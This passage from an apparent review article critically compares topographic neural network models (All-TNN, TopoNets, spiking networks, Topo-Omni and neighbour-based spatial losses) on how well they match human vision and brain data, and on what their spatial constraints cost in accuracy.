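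Neither the architecture nor the loss favours the middle of the image, but photographers usually put their subject there. The smoothness loss penalises variety equally everywhere, so the network benefits most from varied detectors where the photographs contain the most useful information. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained an All-TNN on photographs shifted 30 pixels down and to the right, a fifth of the image's width. The region with the most varied detectors shifted in the same direction.

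Lu and colleagues relate this pattern to cortical magnification, the way V1 devotes far more neurons to each degree of the visual field near the centre of gaze than in the periphery. The All-TNN has no such magnification because it has the same number of units for every image position. They argue that the network could acquire it by losing redundant units. They silenced either the quarter of units in the least varied surroundings or the quarter in the most varied, and measured accuracy again.

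| Network | Intact | Least varied quarter silenced | Most varied quarter silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally connected | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=1$ | 34.5% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=10$ | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=100$ | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| All-TNN, shifted photographs | 25% | 22.1% | 3.5% |

Silencing the varied units did far more damage in every All-TNN. But these units also receive input from the main object, so silencing them removes some of the network's information about it, which would do damage even if they all detected the same feature. Lu and colleagues conclude from the shifted network that variety matters, not a position near the edge of the layer. However, the objects had moved together with the varied region, so this control does not separate the effect of variety from that of the objects' position.

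Silencing the supposedly redundant units lowers accuracy more as the map gets smoother, by 4.0 percentage points at a spatial weight of 1, 6.8 at 10 and 11.2 at 100. If uniform orientation preferences made units redundant, the loss should shrink. Units that prefer the same orientation at different image positions may remain useful because they respond to different parts of the image. Silencing a random quarter of the units would give a better baseline than the locally connected network, whose two lesions fall in regions with nearly the same variety of orientation preferences.

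### Energy use on paper

Lu and colleagues also asked whether smooth maps save energy. They borrowed a measure from Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, which estimates how much a network would consume if it consisted of biological neurons:

$$E=\tfrac23\sum_{n}\lvert W_n\rvert\,\lvert X\rvert+\tfrac13\sum_{n}\lvert A_n\rvert .$$

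The first sum is the energy used for transmission at synapses, calculated from the weights $W_n$ of unit $n$ and its inputs $X$. The second is the energy used for firing, calculated from the unit's output $A_n$. A unit with weights $(1,-1)$ and inputs $(3,3)$ has an output of 0, but its synaptic energy is $\tfrac23\times6=4$. In the results section, Lu and colleagues instead describe the synaptic energy as the absolute value of a unit's summed input, which would be zero for this unit.

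After 35 passes through the training photographs, the convolutional network's total was 219 billion in the measure's arbitrary units, and the locally connected network's was 21 billion. The All-TNNs' totals were 20, 14 and 8 billion at spatial weights of 1, 10 and 100. The last two are 36% and 63% lower than the locally connected network's total.

These totals depend on the overall size of the weights, which has little effect on what the networks compute because every layer includes layer normalization. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten raises its synaptic cost tenfold, but normalization cancels the change before the next layer receives it. The gap between the convolutional network and the others could therefore reflect how large weights grow under different training conditions, and so might part of the gap between the All-TNNs and the locally connected network. Comparing the networks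 after rescaling their weights to a common size would show whether they do.

The spatial pattern of energy use does not have this problem, since it compares units within one network. All-TNNs use most energy at the centre of the image, and this concentration increases with the spatial weight. The peak moves when the training photographs are shifted.

### Eighty objects in 25 positions

People recognise objects more easily in places where they usually see them. To measure these biases, Lu and colleagues tested 30 adults aged 21 to 30 with 80 objects cut out of photographs, five in each of 16 categories, such as airplanes, giraffes, pizzas and scissors. After a brief fixation, an object appeared for 40 milliseconds in one of 25 positions on a five-by-five grid. A patchwork of coloured shapes then masked it for 300 milliseconds, and the participant had 2.15 seconds to click one of the 16 category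 names.

Every object appeared once in every position, so each person did 2,000 trials in about three hours. The short exposure kept the task difficult, and the mask probably limited feedback processing after the first sweep of activity through the visual system. This makes the comparison with the All-TNN fairer, because the model has no feedback connections.

Each category has an accuracy map of 25 values, which are the shares of correct answers at each position. Each value rests on only five trials per person but 150 across all participants. The differences between the categories' maps partly followed known divisions of objects. Whether an object is alive explained 10.8% of the variance in these differences beyond what the other predictors explained, and its real-world size explained 3.9%. "Spikiness", one of the two axes that Bao, Tsao and colleagues proposed for macaque IT, had no significant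 effect.

Lu and colleagues gave the networks a similar test, but without masks and with 500 objects per category to make the networks' maps more reliable. The networks mostly failed to recognise objects that fitted into one cell of the grid, so the researchers let objects fill up to three cells by three. An object that size still covers most of the same area when it moves one position over, so the networks' accuracy probably changes more gradually across the grid than people's does. With objects from half to twice this size, the All-TNNs generally still matched people better than the controls did.

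### How well the networks match people

Lu and colleagues made two comparisons. The first correlates a network's accuracy map for each category with the average human map, then averages the correlations over the 16 categories. To find the noise ceiling, they split the participants into two halves, correlated the halves' average maps and corrected for the smaller groups with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$. The ceiling is 0.87, which corresponds to a correlation between the halves of about $r = 0.77$.

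A network could score well on this test merely because it recognises everything best in the middle of the image, as people tend to do. The second comparison is meant to rule that out. For each of the 120 pairs of categories, Lu and colleagues calculated the difference between the two accuracy maps as 1 minus their correlation. They did this for people and for each network, then correlated each network's 120 differences with those for people. The ceiling for this comparison is 0.67.

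| Network | Match to human accuracy maps | Category-specific match |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected | 0.24 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=1$ | 0.29 | 0.070 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=10$ | 0.31 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=100$ | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=10$, self-supervised | 0.27 | −0.014 |
| 2024 TDANN, trained with labels | 0.09 | −0.002 |
| 2024 TDANN, self-supervised | −0.08 | 0.112 |
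| Noise ceiling | 0.87 | 0.67 |

On the first comparison, Lu and colleagues found that the All-TNNs scored clearly higher than the convolutional network, though still only a little over a third of the ceiling. Dropping weight sharing alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.24, so much of the gain does not depend on a map. The smoothness loss, at a spatial weight of 10, adds another 0.07, a third of the total improvement. Smoothness may help because it concentrates varied detectors in the middle of the image, which should bias the network towards the centre. An All-TNN trained on the shifted photographs matched people significantly worse.

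The convolutional network's match is weak even though it can in principle learn something about where objects occur. Its output layer does not share weights, so it can treat positions differently. Lu and colleagues made an artificial training set in which each of nine categories appeared in one favourite position 62.5% of the time, and all the network types could in principle learn such regularities.

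The category-specific result matters more for the claim that topography makes the network behave like people, but it is less well supported. The All-TNN's score of 0.185 is 28% of the ceiling. Lu and colleagues describe it as more than a ninefold improvement on the convolutional network, but the ratio is large mainly because the convolutional network's score is close to zero. At a spatial weight of 1, the All-TNN does no better than the locally connected network.

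The reported confidence intervals are narrow, about ±0.015, but they come from resampling the 30 participants, so they do not show how much the scores would change with 16 different categories. If the 120 differences were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.09, which would put 0.185 about two standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the differences all come from the same 16 maps. The ranking of networks that score between 0.07 and 0.19 could easily change with new categories.

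The second comparison also removes shared biases only approximately. If people recognise one category almost equally well everywhere, its accuracy map will be mostly noise and will look unlike all the others, even if its faint bias has the same shape as theirs. A network could therefore score better on this test by matching people in which categories show strong or weak position effects, without favouring the same positions.

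### Weak scores for the 2024 TDANN

The label-trained TDANN is about as bad as the convolutional control at matching where people recognise objects well, and the self-supervised one tends slightly to recognise objects better where people do worse. This is expected because the TDANN shares weights and so detects the same features in every part of the image.

Lu and colleagues used the released versions of the TDANN, which were trained on ImageNet and have a different architecture, and they acknowledge that this limits the comparison. The training photographs and how they are presented to the network affect its spatial biases, so a low score may reflect the training more than the spatial loss. The comparison is also not evidence against the TDANN's orientation maps or face patches, which Margalit and colleagues compared with brain data in far more detail than anyone has done for the All-TNN.

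### Self-supervised training keeps the maps

Lu and colleagues also trained five All-TNNs with SimCLR at a spatial weight of 10, then froze them and fitted an output layer for the ecoset categories. The networks' accuracy rose to 41.0%, close to the convolutional network's. Part of the gain may come from SimCLR's heavier image alterations, which crop photographs to as little as 8% of their area, against 33% for the label-trained networks, so objects appear in many more positions. Pogodin and colleagues found that locally connected networks improve when trained on the same picture in many positions.

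The All-TNN developed orientation maps, category clusters and the varied centre on both training tasks. This supports the view that the 2024 TDANN failed with labels because of its particular loss and spatial weight.

The match to people's accuracy maps stayed fairly high at 0.27, but the category-specific match disappeared. Lu and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's cropping may teach the network to ignore where an object is, or that the network may need category labels while it learns its features, since here the labels came only after the weights were frozen. They propose trying alterations that leave objects in place. It would also be useful to train an All-TNN on labels with SimCLR's severe crops, because the category-specific match should disappear there too if cropping is the cause.

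## Smoothness losses in larger networks and vision transformers

The All-TNN has only six layers, and giving every unit its own weights makes larger versions computationally demanding. In *TopoNets*, Mayukh Deb, Mainak Deb and Apurva Ratan Murty keep weight sharing and arrange the filters on a sheet. The method adds only one term to the training objective, so they could apply it to deeper convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

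### Comparing weights with a blurred copy

The weights of a layer form a table with one row per output unit. Deb and colleagues lay the rows out on a grid, so that each grid position holds all the incoming weights of one unit. The weights for any single input then form a picture with one number per unit. The loss blurs this picture by shrinking it threefold in height and width and enlarging it again, and then compares the result with the original. If $C_i$ is the picture for input $i$ and $C'_i$ is its blurred copy,

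$$\mathcal L_{\text{topo}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C'_i}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C'_i\rVert},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\tau\,\mathcal L_{\text{topo}} .$$

The fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when blurring leaves the pattern unchanged. As an example, take 16 units on a 4-by-4 grid and blur by a factor of two instead of three, replacing each 2-by-2 block with its average:

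$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&0&-1&0\\-1&-1&1&1\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.75&-0.75&-0.75\\0.75&0.75&-0.75&-0.75\\-0.75&-0.75&0.75&0.75\\-0.75&-0.75&0.75&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the two grids entry by entry and adding up gives 9. The lengths are $\sqrt{12}\approx3.46$ and 3, so the cosine is $9/(3.46\times3)\approx0.87$. Now scramble the same sixteen numbers:

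$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&-1\\0&1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25&-0.25&-0.25\\0.25&0.25&-0.25&-0.25\\0.25&0.25&-0.25&-0.25\\0.25&0.25&-0.25&-0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine falls to $1/3.46\approx0.29$. The units cannot move, so training has to lower the loss by making neighbours' weights more similar. Like the All-TNN's loss, this one ignores the overall size of the weights.

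Deb and colleagues took the idea by analogy from synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes surplus connections, although the loss itself doesn't remove any.

### A sheet for filters and for transformer layers

TopoNet gives each filter in a convolutional layer one position on the sheet, so a layer with 64 filters gets an 8-by-8 sheet and one with 512 filters gets a 16-by-32 sheet. The VTC layer of the 2024 TDANN has a separate unit for each of its 512 filters at each of 49 image positions, or 25,088 units. Because a TopoNet sheet has only one position per filter, it needs no sorting before training, but it also has no retinotopy.

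A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Each block has an attention step, in which the tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which applies the same weights to every token separately. The order of the numbers in a token is as arbitrary as the order of filters in a convolutional layer, so the architecture doesn't assign units positions on a sheet.

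Deb and colleagues add a smoothness loss to the last layer of each feed-forward block in ViT-b32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches and 768 numbers per token. The layer's 768 output units are arranged on a 24-by-32 grid, where each position holds one unit's 3,072 incoming weights. Every patch uses the same weights, so a position on the grid corresponds to a feature rather than a place in the image.

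Each transformer block adds its output to the same running list of 768 numbers, so units at the same position on different blocks' sheets contribute to the same number. Maps in successive blocks should therefore tend to line up. The ITN achieved this alignment by penalising long connections between areas.

*Topoformer* (2025), by Taha Binhuraib, Greta Tuckute and Nicholas Blauch, instead puts the spatial constraint into the attention step of a language model. Most of the language models Deb and colleagues trained had smoother maps than Topoformer, even in the attention layers where Topoformer applies its constraint.

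### Predictions of brain responses

Deb and colleagues trained all their vision networks on ImageNet's 1,000 labelled categories. They matched single units to voxels from the Natural Scenes Dataset, as Margalit and colleagues had done. The correlation, as a fraction of the noise ceiling, was 0.60 for a topographic ResNet-18 and 0.63 for a topographic ResNet-50, compared with 0.54 for the 2024 TDANN. They give no score for the transformer, and none for the same ResNets without the spatial loss, so the contribution of topography is unknown.

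Brain-Score, a platform that averages many tests of how well a network matches neural data, allows a better comparison. The table includes spiking networks that Zhou and colleagues tested on the same benchmarks. All the networks are versions of ResNet-18.

| Network | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial loss | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
| TopoNet, $\tau=10$ | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
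| 2024 TDANN | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |
| Spiking, no spatial loss | 0.682 | 0.308 | 0.397 | 0.710 |
| Spiking, topographic | 0.685 | 0.302 | 0.389 | 0.713 |

The TopoNet beats the TDANN in all four areas, most clearly in IT. But the TDANN learned without labels, so the gap reflects the training task as well as the spatial loss. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-18, the TopoNet scores higher in V1 and V4 and lower in IT. Its V2 score equals the ordinary network's to four decimal places, while TopoNets with other spatial weights score between 0.18 and 0.27 in V2. The identical score looks like a copying error, and if it is, the loss may well lower the V2 score too.

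### Category maps for one network and no test of pinwheels

Deb and colleagues show category maps only for the ResNet-18 with a spatial weight of 10. They used the localizer pictures from the work on human VTC and computed a t-value for each position on the sheet. The face and body maps were similar, with a structural similarity of 0.79 (identical images score 1). The face and scene maps differed, with a score of −0.41. The maps for real-world size and animacy scored 0.46.

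These clusters formed in training with labels, whereas the 2024 TDANN, also a ResNet-18, developed no patches when trained that way. Deb and colleagues did not compare the number, size or position of the clusters with human data. They compared the transformer only on accuracy, smoothness and dimensionality, so whether it has a face cluster remains unknown.

They did not test any network for pinwheels or an orientation map. Their smoothness score is the difference between the highest and lowest points on a curve of response correlation against distance, calculated from responses to photographs. It shows that neighbouring units respond alike, but not which features they respond to. The V1 tests in Brain-Score cover orientation tuning, but they compare the properties of individual neurons without taking their positions into account.

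A pinwheel count would also be unreliable on such small sheets. If orientation preferences repeated twice along each side of a 64-filter layer's 8-by-8 sheet, the sheet would cover an area of four squared column spacings. By the scatter law that Schottdorf and colleagues found in animals, the standard deviation of the pinwheel density would then be about 0.95, so a single map would hardly be enough to distinguish a density of 2 from π.

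### Dimensions and pruning

Effective dimensionality, the measure Margalit and colleagues used for human VTC, was lower in smoother vision networks (correlation of −0.85). It rose with accuracy, but that correlation (0.64) narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Deb and colleagues conclude that topography lowers dimensionality and that poor performance does not. With so few networks, the evidence for the claim about performance is weaker than the evidence for the claim about topography.

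They also describe low dimensionality as brain-like, citing Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner for the claim that networks with fewer dimensions predict high-level visual cortex better. But the cited paper is titled *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, which suggests the opposite.

To test efficiency, the researchers pruned the networks by setting up to 80% of the weights to zero, smallest first. The topographic ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than the ordinary versions, and so did a topographic language model. The researchers report no pruning test for the vision transformer.

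Another test shrinks the network by storing one set of weights for several neighbouring units. In the language model, this removed 80% of the weights in the topographic layers and 19% of those in the whole network, with little harm to performance when the spatial loss was weighted heavily. An 80% cut shrinks the sheet about 2.2-fold in each direction, less than the threefold shrinking in the loss, so training had already pushed the network towards weights that tolerate this compression. In convolutional networks, the same procedure reduced performance to zero.

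### Whether topography makes networks easier to interpret

Deb and colleagues conclude that topography makes networks more interpretable, but they did not measure interpretability. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) measured it in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, using a smaller vision transformer, ViT-S/16, trained on 100 ImageNet categories. They say they use the TopoNet loss, but their printed formula sums the squared differences between neighbouring units' weights. A network can lower that sum by shrinking its weights, as Sander and Hasson found with a similar penalty, so the results may not carry over to TopoNets.

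Monosemanticity is the degree to which a unit responds to one thing only. Ranka and colleagues measured it as

$$M=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a unit's activity across the 100 categories. $M$ is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them and 1 for a unit that responds to a single one. The average was 0.234 without the spatial loss and 0.236 with the strongest one, so individual units became no easier to interpret.

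The spatial loss increased the effect that a category's most active units had on the network's score for that category, relative to random units. For each of 20 categories, the test used the 16 units that the category activated most. It copied their activity from a picture of the category into the network's processing of a different picture and measured how much the category's score changed. Without the spatial loss, the change was 1.68 times as large as with 16 random units. With the strongest loss, it was 2.79 times as large.

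Ranka and colleagues call these groups topographic clusters, but the units were barely closer together than random units, with an average distance on the sheet of 9.95 grid steps against 10.62. The researchers also treated each combination of category and training run as independent in their statistics. When they compared averages for the three runs instead, the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

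They also fitted a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of which should be active at once. The number of active features per token fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. But the method they describe allows at most 32 active features per token, so it is unclear what this drop means.

### Networks that spike

A spiking network runs over a series of time steps, so two units can differ in when they fire as well as in how much. Zhou and colleagues add a loss for each of these differences:

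$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac1M\sum_{k,m}\bigl[\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{rate}}(k,m)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{timing}}(k,m)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over layers $k$ and $M$ randomly chosen windows $m$ in each layer. Each term is half the relative loss of the 2024 TDANN. The rate term compares how often units fire, and the timing term compares how often they fire within a few steps of each other. For example, if one unit fires only at the first of four steps and another fires only at the last, they have the same firing rate, but the timing term treats them as unrelated unless its time window covers a gap of three steps.

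The timing term makes little difference. With both terms at a weight of 50, the orientation map of the spiking ResNet-18 had a smoothness of 0.767, against 0.755 with the rate term alone. Zhou and colleagues describe prominent pinwheels in the map but report no pinwheel count in the main paper to compare with π. With the spatial loss, the overlap between face and body selectivity in the last layer rose from 0.15 to 0.63, and the overlap between character and place selectivity fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

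They also applied the loss to Spikformer, a transformer with spiking units, by assigning a sheet to the linear layer after each attention step. They report no drop in accuracy. The main paper again shows no maps from the transformer, only from the spiking ResNet-18 and a spiking recurrent network.

Topography contributes almost nothing to the topographic spiking network's high IT score in the Brain-Score table. The spiking network without a spatial loss scores 0.710, and the loss adds less than 0.003 while slightly lowering the V2 and V4 scores. The topographic network did withstand noise and deliberately misleading changes to images better, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

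### Topo-Omni puts a whole model on one sheet

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, built Topo-Omni by modifying an already trained model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, instead of training a new one. This transformer takes in video, sound and text, and has 32 layers for vision, 32 for sound and 36 for language. Each layer had a separate sheet in the earlier models, but Topo-Omni places the sheets of successive layers edge to edge. The vision and sound parts lie side by side, with the language part on top, and the spatial loss compares units across all these borders.

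After each layer, the researchers insert a square weight matrix, $W$, that maps the layer's activity onto the sheet. The inverse of $W$ maps it back before the next layer. $W$ starts close to the identity matrix, so it changes the activity very little at first, and training then adjusts it. Each sheet unit can therefore become a mixture of the model's original units. For example, if two original units respond as $a$ and $b$, two sheet units can hold $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the inverse recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly.

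This means the model can lower its spatial loss by changing $W$ alone, without changing what it computes. Topo-Omni therefore resembles a self-organizing map fitted to a trained network more than the earlier topographic networks do, and it provides little evidence about whether a spatial loss changes what a network learns.

The spatial loss is half of the TDANN's relative loss and has a weight of 20. The task loss uses 4,364 videos with captions written by the original model, so it mainly keeps the model's behaviour close to the original's.

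### Selectivity for faces, words and other categories

AlKhamissi and colleagues showed videos to Topo-Omni that had previously been used to locate brain regions in people. For each category, they took the most selective 1% of units and measured their responses to ten conditions, five visual and five auditory. They then correlated these ten values with the average responses of the matching brain region in six people.

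| Category | d′ in the model | Correlation with the human region | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| Objects | 0.14 | 0.89 | below 0.001 |
| Scenes | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.077 |
| Words | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.063 |
| Bodies | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Only the face and object results are significant. The scene and word results are trends, and the body units responded about as strongly to faces as to bodies. Selectivity is also modest for the top 1% of units. The face units exceed the 0.2 threshold that Shi and colleagues set for macaque face cells, but the word units fall just below it.

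Even the face result depends on the type of correlation. An ordinary correlation over ten values can be high because both profiles peak sharply at faces. A rank correlation also depends on the order of the other nine values, and by that measure the face match was not significant. Across the regions, the average rank correlation was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for a version trained without the spatial loss. The selectivity thus comes from the original model, and the spatial loss gathers the selective units together. These units formed larger clusters in Topo-Omni for every category tested, and without the spatial loss they were scattered.

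Part of Topo-Omni's sheet also maps position in the visual field, which the researchers measured with rotating wedges and shrinking rings. They first smoothed the activity with a filter about four units wide, which makes the maps look more ordered. They report no clear pinwheels, and preferred positions do not move outwards from layer to layer. They did not use gratings to test for an orientation map.

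The clusters also affect what the model recognises. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of face units, the model almost stopped recognising faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects. In the ITN, by contrast, silencing a face patch also harmed recognition in the other domains. However, Blauch and colleagues silenced their units completely, while AlKhamissi and colleagues subtracted the average difference between responses to faces and to other things. This removes mainly face information, so it should harm the other categories less.

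### New clusters checked in people

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for regions that nobody had described. They took short films that 83 people had watched in a scanner, cut them into two-second segments and grouped the segments by meaning with a separate model. They split a group further when its parts drove Topo-Omni's units more strongly than the whole did, judged by the median t-value across units. They then looked for brain areas that responded more to one group than to all the others.

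Three groups of segments gave reliable results. Segments with faces activated the front part of the inferior temporal cortex, near the known face regions. Segments with animals and segments with natural landscapes activated the frontal pole and the lateral prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right. AlKhamissi and colleagues present the animal and landscape areas as new findings.

The evidence that these areas prefer animals or landscapes is thin. All 135 animal segments came from one film and all 105 landscape segments from another, about mountain biking. Each comparison therefore sets one film against all the rest, and the two films may also have differed in sound, pace or emotional tone. Showing animals and landscapes from many films would separate these explanations. The researchers ask for independent pictures, new participants and tests that disrupt the prefrontal areas.

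The check does not test the sheet either, because the median t-value does not depend on where units lie. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a version without topography could have found the groups. Topo-Omni also has no counterpart to the prefrontal cortex, so it could not have predicted the location.

### What order costs in accuracy

| Network | Test | Without spatial loss | With spatial loss |
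|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 TDANN | ImageNet, self-supervised | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| TopoNet ResNet-18, 8 layers | ImageNet | – | 3% lower |
| TopoNet ResNet-18, 19 layers | ImageNet | – | 7% lower |
| TopoNet ResNet-18, $\tau=50$ | ImageNet | – | 25% lower |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=10$ | ecoset | 36.9% | 36.0% |
| Spiking ResNet-18 | ImageNet | about 58.5% | 58.3–58.7% |
| ViT-S/16, weak loss | 100 ImageNet categories | 61.2% | 61.4% |
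| ViT-S/16, strong loss | 100 ImageNet categories | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Topo-Omni | questions about images, sound and text | 43.7% | 43.8% |

The drop in accuracy depends on how many layers the smoothness loss is applied to and how strong it is. When Deb and colleagues constrained the same number of layers as in the 2024 TDANN, their ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 3%, and with all 19 layers constrained it fell by 7%. They report the TDANN's drop as 6% in the main text and 5% in the appendix.

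Using a larger network can offset the drop in accuracy caused by a smoothness loss. The topographic ResNet-50 with a spatial weight of 1 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18. The topographic ViT-b32 was more accurate than the topographic ResNet-18s of similar smoothness, but Deb and colleagues do not state how much accuracy it lost relative to an ordinary ViT-b32.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of an accuracy drop in their spiking network to its use of timing, but the network's accuracy is low to begin with. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on labels reaches about 70% on ImageNet, so a TopoNet that has lost seven points is still more accurate than the spiking network. A less accurate network may have less accuracy to lose. In Topo-Omni, the invertible step between the layers and the sheet explains why topographic order doesn't reduce performance.

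Published accuracy drops are also hard to compare. Deb and colleagues report a 41% drop for LLCNN-G, a convolutional network with lateral connections between nearby filters, while Zhou and colleagues report 16.57%. Some of the difference may arise because the papers use different baselines, or because one gives the drop in percentage points and the other gives it relative to the starting accuracy.

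## Similar activity, similar weights or lateral connections: whether the constraint matters

The 2024 TDANN makes neighbouring units respond alike, while the All-TNN and TopoNets give them similar weights. Other networks form maps without a spatial loss. If very different rules lead to the same maps, the maps are poor evidence about which rule cortex follows.

### Clusters written into the loss

Nhut Truong and Uri Hasson argue in *Beyond topography* that many spatial losses build in the result they are meant to explain. A loss over all pairs of units falls when nearby units respond alike and distant units respond differently. The network can lower it by gathering similar units into one region, so finding such a region after training is expected. A loss on immediate neighbours is less restrictive because it does not penalise similar units for being far apart.

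In a hypothetical row of 60 units, 6 millimetres long, 40 units respond identically to faces and 20 respond identically to places, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The face units can form one block beside the place units, or the place units can sit in the middle and split the face units into two blocks of 20. The relative spatial loss of the 2024 TDANN is 0.42 for the single block and 0.78 for the split one. A neighbour loss, which averages $1-r$ over the 59 pairs of adjacent units, is 0.017 for the single block and 0.034 for the split one, because splitting the block adds only one border. Both losses favour the single block, but the neighbour loss does so only slightly.

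The objection applies fully to the 2020 TDANN, whose loss contains a measured curve of correlation against distance. It applies less to the 2024 version, which compares units only within windows. The V1 layer's windows are too small to hold a full cycle of orientation preferences, so the loss does not specify the repeating pattern. The VTC layer's windows are 31 millimetres wide on a 70-millimetre sheet, wide enough to shape whole patches.

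Even there, the loss builds in only a tendency to cluster. It does not determine what the patches prefer or which patches lie side by side, so the overlap between face and body patches is not built in. It does not guarantee patches either, since the same loss at the same spatial weight produced none when Margalit and colleagues trained on labels.

### One network under two neighbour rules

Truong and Hasson compared two losses that act only on immediately neighbouring units. The activity loss penalises $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between two neighbours' responses across a batch of images. The weight loss penalises the Euclidean distance between two neighbours' incoming weight vectors.

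The main experiments are small. Some networks learned to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and others learned ten categories of tiny photographs (CIFAR-10). Each had one 11-by-11 sheet of units just before the output. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks under each rule at each of six spatial weights, plus ten without a spatial loss. They then added a 16-by-16 sheet to a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 100 ImageNet categories, with five networks per condition.

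In the small networks, the spatial loss slightly raised accuracy on digits at low weights, but lowered it by up to 2% on photographs. In the ResNet-34, it made almost no difference, perhaps because the network started with good features for these categories. The other results for the ResNet-34 differ much more:

| | No spatial loss | Activity rule, weight 0.3 | Activity rule, weight 1 | Weight rule, weight 0.3 | Weight rule, weight 1 |
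|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Smoothness (Moran's I) | about 0 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 38.1 | 21.2 |
| The same, after rescaling | 51.6 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 21.2 |
| Pictures that withstood attack | 25% | 29% | 36% | 40% | 50% |

Moran's I measures how similarly neighbouring units respond to a single picture. It is about 0 for a random arrangement and approaches 1 for a very smooth one. Both rules produced smooth maps, but only the weight rule produced localization, meaning that strongly correlated units lay close together. Under the activity rule, nearly all pairs of units in the ResNet-34 correlated above 0.96, wherever they were on the sheet. In the small networks, the weight rule made neighbours' responses slightly more correlated than the activity rule did, although it does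 not use responses.

### A shared signal that satisfies the activity rule

An effective dimensionality of 1.03 would normally mean that all 256 units carry the same information, which is impossible in a network that sorts 100 categories with 89% accuracy. Truong and Hasson suspected a strong signal shared by the whole sheet. When they rescaled each picture's 256 responses to the same overall length, removing differences in total strength between pictures, the dimensionality rose to 49.2, close to the value without a spatial loss.

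A small example shows how the activity rule encourages this. Suppose two neighbours respond to four pictures with $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so their correlation is 0 and their loss is 1. If both also receive the signal $(10,-10,-10,10)$, their correlation rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01, although the difference between their responses does not change. The weight rule does not reward this solution, because adding the same weights to both units leaves the distance between their weight lists unchanged.

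The relative loss does not reward a shared signal either. If every unit has a variance of 1 and receives the same signal with a variance of 100, each correlation $r$ becomes $(r+100)/101$. This change is linear, so it does not alter the relation between correlation and distance, or the loss. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of activity losses restricted to neighbours, not of the TDANN's loss. Dropping the comparison with more distant units answers the objection that clusters are built in, but it also allows a solution with no clusters.

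Under the weight rule, rescaling barely changed the dimensionality, so the layer did use fewer independent directions. Truong and Hasson conclude that low dimensionality in a topographic network may or may not indicate a compressed code. The same rescaling check would be useful for the 2024 TDANN, whose spatial loss also lowered dimensionality.

### Robustness and tuning

The weight rule gave the clearest protection against noise added to the output weights. On digits, this noise lowered accuracy by up to 5% under the weight rule and up to 20% under the activity rule. The weight rule's advantage over networks without a spatial loss also held for the ResNet-34. Part of this advantage may come from scale, because a network can satisfy the weight rule by shrinking the weights into the sheet. The sheet's activity then weakens, the output weights grow to compensate, and noise of a fixed size matters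 less. Rescaling the layers to a common size before adding the noise would test this.

When the pictures were noisy, the activity rule was usually the most robust in the small networks. In the ResNet-34, the weight rule was more often the most robust, though by small margins. At the strongest level of white noise, the ResNet-34 without a spatial loss lost 26.1 percentage points. Networks with the weight rule lost about half a point less, and those with the activity rule lost 1.0 to 1.5 points more. When the researchers turned random pixels black or white, the network without a spatial loss did best at four of the five noise levels.

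The attack in the table shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. At the higher spatial weight, the weight rule doubled the share of pictures that the network still classified correctly after every tested shift. For the pictures that the network misclassified, the shift needed was about the same size in all conditions. The test used only 100 pictures, each chosen as the most typical of its category.

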